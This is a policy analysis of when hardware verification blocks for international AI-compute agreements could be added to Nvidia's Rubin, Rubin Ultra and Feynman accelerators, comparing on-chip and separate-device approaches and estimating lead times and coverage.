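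Requiring a new approval for each revision would add work for companies that revise their chips often. Intel would have needed one for each of its 12 steppings of Sapphire Rapids, and Nvidia would have needed one just before production for its 2024 mask change to Blackwell. An agreement could allow a quick review when software shows that a change leaves the block and all signals connected to it untouched, and require a full review otherwise.

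### On the accelerator or beside it

Given these difficulties, it may be better to keep the verification hardware off the accelerator. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, and a block on the chip supports only one of them. Another uses network taps, which are separate devices that record data passing between chips, and a third uses separate sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

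They argue against relying on the accelerator because the same chip would both run the workload and check it. Improving the security of the check may then mean delaying, replacing or finding a new supplier for the whole accelerator. Designers tend to favour speed over security, the two sides may not trust the same factory, and nobody can repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate device can be simple and slow, and both sides can agree on its design, watch its manufacture and scan it. It can also work with accelerators already installed.

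Petrie and Aarne see more value in integration. Signals that never leave the die are much harder for attackers to alter. If the guarantee processor and the accelerator share masks, nobody can divert accelerators that don't yet have the processor. A retrofitted device is easier to disconnect, and a skilled attacker may be able to feed it false data when it reads the accelerator's memory through other components. But Petrie and Aarne accept that deep integration makes audits harder, and suggest putting the guarantee processor in a distinct block whose design the company can publish.

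The two positions are closer than they look. Baker and colleagues agree that on-chip checks give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, while separate devices must infer this from outside. They also say nobody yet knows how to confirm from network data that a cluster ran only the declared workload. And they count Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor as a separate device when it is on the network interface. Several of the arguments also change when the company adds the block late.

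| Argument | Effect of adding the block late |
|---|---|
| Signals on the die are hard to alter | Weaker, because the block may depend on a long wire in the upper metal |
| Every accelerator has the block because it is in the same masks | Fails for accelerators made before the respin |
| Inspectors can audit a distinct, published block | Weaker if its gates are scattered spare cells; unchanged in a reserved area |
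| Integration takes years | Weaker for a gating hook, which can join a planned respin |
| Nobody can repair a hardware flaw after manufacture | Stronger, because there is less time to find flaws first |
| The two sides may not trust the same designer or factory | Unchanged |
| Separate devices have to infer what the accelerator is doing | Unchanged |

Adding the block late therefore removes much of what makes integration attractive, especially the guarantee that every accelerator has it. The main benefit of a late change is speed. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, but that is for a full guarantee processor, which cannot be made from spare cells. Baker and colleagues' strongest objection is that a country may not trust the designer or factory, and this applies equally to a block planned from the start.

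For a late change, splitting the work between a separate device and the accelerator looks more promising than relying on either alone. A device that both sides have vetted could do the checking, and a gating hook on the accelerator could close the links when the device stops authorizing them. The hook is small enough for inspectors to examine closely, and the device can be replaced if it proves insecure. The connection between them would still need protection, because an attacker who can imitate the device can open the links.

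Such a hook also lets a monitoring system stop a country's accelerators, and a rival could misuse that power. Baker and colleagues suggest an alternative for offline licences that would work here too. The inspected country's own chips would issue the permissions, and the other side would only monitor messages to and from those chips, so it would know which accelerators were running but could not stop them. To guard against sabotage of the issuing chips, the inspected country could keep spares in a secure place where the other side can confirm they remain unused.

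## Which chip generation could carry the block first

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a government, or Nvidia itself, decides that Nvidia's accelerators must carry a verification block. On that day, the Rubin generation is in volume production. The masks for the next generation, Rubin Ultra, probably exist, and engineers are probably writing the RTL for Feynman, the generation after that.

On the estimates below, a gating hook could ship in Rubin chips from July 2027 if everything goes well, or from June 2028 if it doesn't. A licence-checking block would more likely have to wait for Feynman in the second half of 2028. A guarantee processor on the main computing die would probably have to wait for an architecture that Nvidia might launch around 2030.

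### Where each generation stands

Nvidia introduces a new GPU architecture about every two years and an update in the years between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). The article describes a March 2026 roadmap with Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, but his interim successor, Colette Kress, said in that month's quarterly results that the roadmap was "on track".

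Rubin has the firmest dates. Nvidia delivered the first samples in February 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA priorisiert KI-Rechenzentren*. Production shipments began in August and earned nearly $20 billion by 25 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If the wafers took 14 to 20 weeks and assembly and test took 4 to 8 weeks, the version sampled in February taped out between about August and October 2025. Rubin therefore took about 10 to 12 months from that tape-out to production shipments.

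If Rubin Ultra takes as long and ships in August 2027, it taped out between August and October 2026. Hardwareluxx's *Probleme beim Packaging* (2026) reports that the first samples were apparently due in 2026, which fits this estimate. But the design may have changed since then. The March roadmap put four computing dies in each package. In June, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had dropped this version, and *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) cited manufacturing concerns. Hardwareluxx suspects that the large package warped, so some dies lost contact with the connections beneath them. Nvidia had not commented.

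If the replacement design for Rubin Ultra uses the same computing die as Rubin, one set of new metal masks could add a verification hook to both products. Hardwareluxx describes the cancelled version of Rubin Ultra as four Rubin dies joined together. However, Rubin Ultra is due to use a newer type of memory, and a different memory interface could require a different die.

A second reported delay affects the cabinet designed for 144 Rubin Ultra packages. SemiAnalysis reported that it has slipped by a year because one of its circuit boards is hard to make, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Swings In Premarket*. About ten days later, Nvidia said its roadmap was intact. Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin machines but did not address the delay, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang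 vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*. A late cabinet does not reopen the chip's design, though it could push more Rubin Ultra sales into 2028.

Feynman is a new architecture with stacked dies and custom memory. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia durmuyor* gives a forecast of mass production in the second half of 2028 but notes that neither Nvidia nor its manufacturer, TSMC, has confirmed the production details. If Feynman follows Rubin's timing, it will tape out between July 2027 and February 2028. If RTL work starts a year before tape-out, it began or will begin between July 2026 and February 2027. Tape-out could be earlier, because a new process and stacked dies may lengthen the time between tape-out and shipment.

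Outside Nvidia, OpenAI's Jalapeño is a useful comparison because OpenAI has said how long its design took. Samples were running in June 2026. If the first batch took between 8 weeks (rushed) and 28 weeks (ordinary), the tape-out fell between December 2025 and April 2026. Tape-out dates for Google's TPUs or AMD's accelerators could be estimated the same way, given a sample date for each.

| Chip | Tape-out | Production shipments | Likely state on 1 January 2027 |
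|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | August to October 2025 (inferred) | August 2026 | Volume production |
| Rubin Ultra | August to October 2026 (inferred) | 2027 (planned); August (assumed) | Masks made, first chips under test |
| Feynman | July 2027 to February 2028 (inferred) | Second half of 2028 (reported) | RTL in progress |
| Next Nvidia architecture | July 2029 to February 2030 (inferred) | Second half of 2030 (inferred from the two-year rhythm) | Early planning at most |
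| OpenAI's Jalapeño | December 2025 to April 2026 (inferred) | End of 2026 (planned) | First deployments |

### How the calendar works

Let D be the date of the decision, P the time needed to design the block and fit it to the chip, and C the time needed to check the result before release. Each route has a last possible date, L, for each generation, such as the RTL freeze, the tape-out or the end of production. A route reaches a generation if

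D + P + C ≤ L.

The first chips with the block ship at D + P + C + M, where M covers masks, wafers, packaging and qualification. Missing L by a week can therefore delay the block by a year or more, because the company has to wait for the next generation or find another way to add it.

P and C together are assumed to take 8 to 24 weeks for a gating hook, 26 to 52 weeks for a licence-checking block, and two to three years for a guarantee processor. The two-year figure draws on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which suggests that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. These periods include the company's own tests but no evaluation by outside experts. If outsiders have to approve the design before the company orders masks, every date will be later by the length of their review.

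The wafer and assembly times in the next table come from the earlier estimates for held and new wafers. The mask and qualification times are assumptions.

| Step | Metal-only respin, fast | Metal-only respin, slow | Full mask set, fast | Full mask set, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the masks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Wafers, assembly and test | 11 weeks | 28 weeks | 18 weeks | 28 weeks |
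| Qualification | 6 weeks | 16 weeks | 12 weeks | 24 weeks |
| Total (M) | 19 weeks | 50 weeks | 34 weeks | 60 weeks |

Rubin's own 10 to 12 months fall inside the range for a full mask set, which is some reassurance that the assumptions are reasonable.

For a hook in Rubin, the fast case takes 8 weeks of design and checking and 19 weeks of manufacture, so the first chips ship on 9 July 2027. In the slow case, those steps take 24 and 50 weeks, and the first chips ship on 2 June 2028. Rubin should still be in production on either date. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products, which are two generations older than Rubin, to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Sales of Blackwell Ultra were also still growing after Rubin's launch.

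### The earliest chips on each route

The table applies the same steps to every route. Each range runs from the fast case to the slow case, and the dates show when chips with the block would ship.

| Route | Gating hook | Licence-checking block | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on the security subsystem | Unnecessary if firmware can already close the links | Same function without the circuit, on Blackwell and Rubin: July 2027 for a basic version, July 2028 to January 2031 for a hardened one | Not possible |
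| Metal-only respin with spare or configurable cells | Rubin or Rubin Ultra: July 2027 to June 2028 | Same chips, if they have a dense area of configurable cells: November 2027 to December 2028 | Not possible |
| Major stepping with new base layers | Rubin or Rubin Ultra: October 2027 to August 2028 | Rubin or Rubin Ultra, if there is room: February 2028 to February 2029 | Amounts to a new design |
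| RTL change or ECO before tape-out | Every Feynman chip: second half of 2028 | Every Feynman chip if ready in time, otherwise the 2029 update | New architecture in 2030, or 2032 if late |
| Island reserved in Feynman, wired later | Little gain over ordinary spare cells | Feynman: second half of 2028, by December at the latest | Too large for an island |
| Separate die in the package | Must be on the computing die | Packages with a spare connection: February 2028 to February 2029 | Packages with a suitable connection: August 2029 to February 2031 |
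| Separate device on the board or network | Must be on the computing die | Installed chips: February 2028 to February 2029 | Installed chips: August 2029 to February 2031 |

The last row assumes the device uses a newly designed chip. A device built from chips already on sale could be made without new masks and arrive up to eight months sooner in the fast case.

The firmware dates use the earlier estimates of six months for a basic location check and 18 months to 4 years for security that can withstand a capable attacker. A basic licence check might take longer than a location check, because it has to stop the chip as well as report on it. If the licence check were ready in July 2027, when the hook could arrive in the fastest case, the two would make an enforceable licence possible on newly made Rubin chips about a year before Feynman, with no need to build a signature circuit. That would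 also be before the Chip Security Act's first requirement, which would fall due in December 2027 if the Act became law in December 2026. In the slow case, the hook would arrive six months after that date.

A major stepping of Rubin looks less attractive. It could bring a licence-checking block to customers by February 2028, but by then Rubin would have been on sale for 18 months and Feynman would be due within the year. Nvidia would have to find room on a finished die and pay for a full set of masks to get a few quarters of coverage. The case would be stronger if Nvidia needed new base layers anyway to repair a fault.

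Feynman is the first generation in which every chip could have a block from the start. A hook would be ready between late February and mid-June 2027, before the earliest estimated tape-out date. A licence-checking block would be ready between July and December 2027. If Feynman tapes out in July 2027, that block would be ready in time only in the fast case, but a tape-out in February 2028 would leave time for the slow case too. A block of that size may also have to be ready well before tape-out. If Nvidia freezes Feynman's RTL six months before tape-out, which is a guess, the freeze would fall between January and August 2027, and the company would probably have to waive its rule against new functions to add the block.

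Reserving an island avoids most of that risk, because Nvidia could do it within weeks of the decision and settle the block's design later. Suppose Feynman tapes out in July 2027 and the block isn't ready until December. With an island, Nvidia can order new metal masks and ship chips with the block by December 2028, at most a few months after Feynman launches. Without one, the block has to wait for the 2029 update. But Feynman's process may make later metal changes harder. UDN expects Feynman to use TSMC's A16 process (*後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈*). A16's back-side power wiring would require redesigned configurable cells.

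A guarantee processor on the computing die would almost certainly be ready too late for Feynman. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that Nvidia takes three years to bring a major architectural change from design to rollout, so Feynman's design would have started in the second half of 2025. At the same pace, design of an architecture launched in late 2030 would start in late 2027. Nvidia would have to reserve area and data connections for the guarantee processor then, more than a year before the processor was ready.

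Feynman's custom memory might offer an earlier place for the block. Petrie and Aarne list a modified memory stack as one option for a guarantee processor, and a memory maker already designing custom memory for Nvidia might have an opportunity to add such a processor. A processor that takes two years to develop would not be ready for the first Feynman stacks, but a later version of the stack could carry it if the connections to the computing die stayed the same.

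### How much of a generation a mid-life change covers

A stepping in the middle of a generation leaves the earlier chips as they were. If sales grow by a factor g each quarter and a generation sells for N quarters, the share of its chips that carry a block introduced after k quarters is

(gᴺ − gᵏ) / (gᴺ − 1).

If sales are constant, the share of chips sold after the change is (N − k)/N, where N is the total number of quarters of sales and k is the number before the change. For eight quarters of sales and a change after three, that share is 62.5%. If sales grow 15% a quarter, it rises to about 75%, because more of the chips are sold late.

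Growth of 15% a quarter compounds to about 75% a year. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Nvidia expects its total revenue to grow by about that much in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028. A single chip generation is unlikely to grow steadily for two years, though, because its successor takes over some of its sales. The last column of the table therefore uses an invented pattern in which quarterly sales rise from 1 unit to 4 and fall back to 1.

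| Block introduced after | Constant sales | Sales growing 15% a quarter | Sales that rise and then fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 quarters | 62.5% | 75% | 70% |
| 4 quarters | 50% | 64% | 50% |
| 7 quarters | 12.5% | 19% | 5% |

A decision in January 2027 would be too late to change Rubin three quarters into its production run. The changed chips would arrive in July 2027 in the fast case, about four quarters into the run, and in June 2028 in the slow case, about seven quarters in. Between a twentieth and two-thirds of Rubin chips would have the verification block, depending mostly on how quickly Nvidia acted.

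Rubin Ultra does better. If it launches in August 2027, a hook ready in July could be in every chip. In the slow case, the hook would arrive after slightly more than three quarters, so the shares in the table's first row are a little too high for that case. This assumes that Nvidia can change both products at the same time.

A delay to Rubin would increase the share of its chips that could carry the block. UDN reports an industry rumour that a memory shortage has moved Rubin's volume production from the end of 2026 to the first half of 2027. If that is true, fewer chips will have left the factory before the new masks are ready. Nvidia's figures are evidence against a delay, since the company describes the first quarter as the fastest product launch in its history.

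If Nvidia sold 4 million chips of one generation and 75% had the block, 1 million would not, which is more than 60 times the 16,000 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3. These early chips would be just as fast as the later ones, so anyone who wanted to avoid the rule would look for them. An agreement that relies on a mid-generation stepping therefore needs a record of who owns the earlier chips and another way to check them, such as new firmware or a separate device.

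That applies more strongly to a country that cannot buy the newest accelerators. Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China in its forecast for the quarter to January 2027. If that holds, a hook in Rubin would not cover the Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres, which are mostly older. Petrie and Aarne similarly say that retrofitted devices may be especially important for countries barred from buying Nvidia's newest generation.

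### What the published estimates measure

Governance reports give lead times that look inconsistent, partly because they measure them between different events. None of the reports seems to cover a metal-only respin.

| Estimate | Length | What it counts | Effect of a metal-only respin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne, new designs | 1 to 4 years | Adding changes to all leading accelerator designs | Shorter, for a gating hook |
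| Petrie and Aarne, replacement | 2.7 to 3.9 years | From the launch of a new generation until the old one is no longer useful at the frontier | None |
| Scher and Thiergart | Under 2 years | Designing and testing one guarantee processor that others can retrofit | None |
| CNAS | 18 months to 4 years | Work by leading firms to secure chips against physical attack | None |
| *Defying Moore* | About 18 months | From RTL to the first tests of real silicon | Skips most of it |

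Petrie and Aarne add their two figures to estimate that accelerators with the guarantee processor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the rest in frontier development. Counted from January 2027, that period would end between September 2030 and late 2034. They base the replacement figure on an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute, of how quickly new generations have come to dominate Nvidia's installed computing power.

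A metal-only respin shortens only the first interval. If replacement starts with the first generation in which every chip has the hook, it starts with Rubin Ultra in August 2027 in the fast case and Feynman in about October 2028 in the slow case. Adding the replacement time gives a total of 3.3 to 5.7 years, so hooked chips would dominate between the spring of 2030 and the autumn of 2032. The respin saves about five months in the fast case and more than two years in the slow case, but the hook is a much weaker device because it cannot inspect a workload.

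The replacement time is longer than the whole respin in every case, and it may be getting longer. Petrie and Aarne warn that it would increase if the total stock of computing power grew more slowly. So far the stock is growing fast, but old chips are also keeping their value. Observer reported that Kress told investors customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. High rents show that owners will keep old accelerators running, but not that anyone still trains frontier models on them, which is what Petrie and Aarne's figure measures.

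An agreement could also shorten the replacement time, for example by requiring owners to register, retrofit or retire old chips. This would probably save more time than a faster respin but cost far more.

The work CNAS describes also takes as long as before. CNAS thinks companies could close the gaps in function with moderate effort and calls physical security the main technical difficulty. It expects the mechanisms to take months at best, and more likely years. It suggests starting with firmware, then making chips show signs of tampering, and leaving the strongest protection to later generations. A hook would fit between the first two steps. Governments could use it while inspectors can visit the chips, but could rely on it alone only once the security processor behind it was much harder to attack.

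A hook might be enough for one rule that Scher and Thiergart describe. Groups of perhaps 128 accelerators would keep fast links among themselves, but each group's outside connection would be too slow for the data that chips exchange during training, though fast enough for the text of a chatbot's answers. Scher and Thiergart consider this feasible with minor changes to existing technology, if inspectors can visit the site. A hook could support this limit by slowing the chip's own outside link, but traffic that leaves through a separate network card would need its own restriction.

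### Whether AI tools move the deadlines

If AI tools now let companies design chips in months, a block approved in 2027 might go into a new architecture before 2030. The main evidence is that the Jalapeño chip reportedly went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* notes that a leading accelerator normally takes 18 to 24 months to reach tape-out, and that even this counts as fast.

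OpenAI attributes the speed to collaboration between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon, and the use of its own models for some of the work. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, says his team starts hundreds of AI agents overnight to test the design, repair its timing and reduce its area. The agents run the design software, read its logs, work out what went wrong, change the settings and try again, while human engineers direct the work.

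It is unknown how much of the time saved was due to the agents. Futurum points out that Broadcom had spent ten years developing its packaging methods, partly on Google's TPUs, and that Jalapeño could use an existing manufacturing system. Futurum expects a company without these advantages to need close to the normal time. Tom's Hardware infers from the March roadmap that Nvidia has cut its CPU development time from four years to two, which is further evidence that design cycles are getting shorter but does not show that AI was the cause.

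The nine months also leave out everything after tape-out. If Jalapeño taped out between December 2025 and April 2026 and reaches data centres at the end of 2026, as planned, manufacture and testing will have taken another 8 to 13 months. Design, manufacture and testing together would then take 17 to 22 months, compared with 26 to 37 months for a chip that took 18 to 24 months to design. Because agents cannot speed up wafer fabrication, halving the design time shortens the wait for a finished chip by little more than a third.

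OpenAI does not seem to have said when it froze Jalapeño's RTL or floorplan, so we can only illustrate the effect on these deadlines with a hypothetical example. In an 18-month design, the RTL freeze might come after 12 months, six months before tape-out. If AI tools compressed every stage equally, the freeze in a nine-month design would come after six months, three months before tape-out.

- If the company keeps its launch date, it starts the design nine months later, and the freeze moves three months later.
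- If the company starts on the original date and launches sooner, the freeze moves six months earlier.

Nvidia's annual releases make the first outcome plausible for its chips. Feynman's freeze would then fall between April and November 2027 instead of between January and August, which would give a licence-checking block a much better chance of getting in without a waiver. OpenAI was designing its first chip and had good reason to launch as soon as it could. A company in that position reaches the deadline for its current chip sooner, but it can also start on the next one sooner.

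A nine-month cycle could therefore help a large block more than a small one, but no finished guarantee processor exists. If one were ready by 1 January 2027, OpenAI could begin a second chip that day with the processor in its architecture. The chip would tape out in October 2027 and reach data centres between June and November 2028, about two years before the Nvidia architecture that could carry one. If developing the processor takes until January 2029, that work would be the main source of delay, and a nine-month chip design started then would reach data centres between June and November 2030, about the same time as Nvidia's.

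AI tools might speed up that development too, though its slow parts include building tamper-proof enclosures and attacking real prototypes. They could save only a little time on a gating hook. If they halved the 8 to 24 weeks of design and checking, the first Rubin chips with a hook would ship in June 2027 instead of July, or in March 2028 instead of June.
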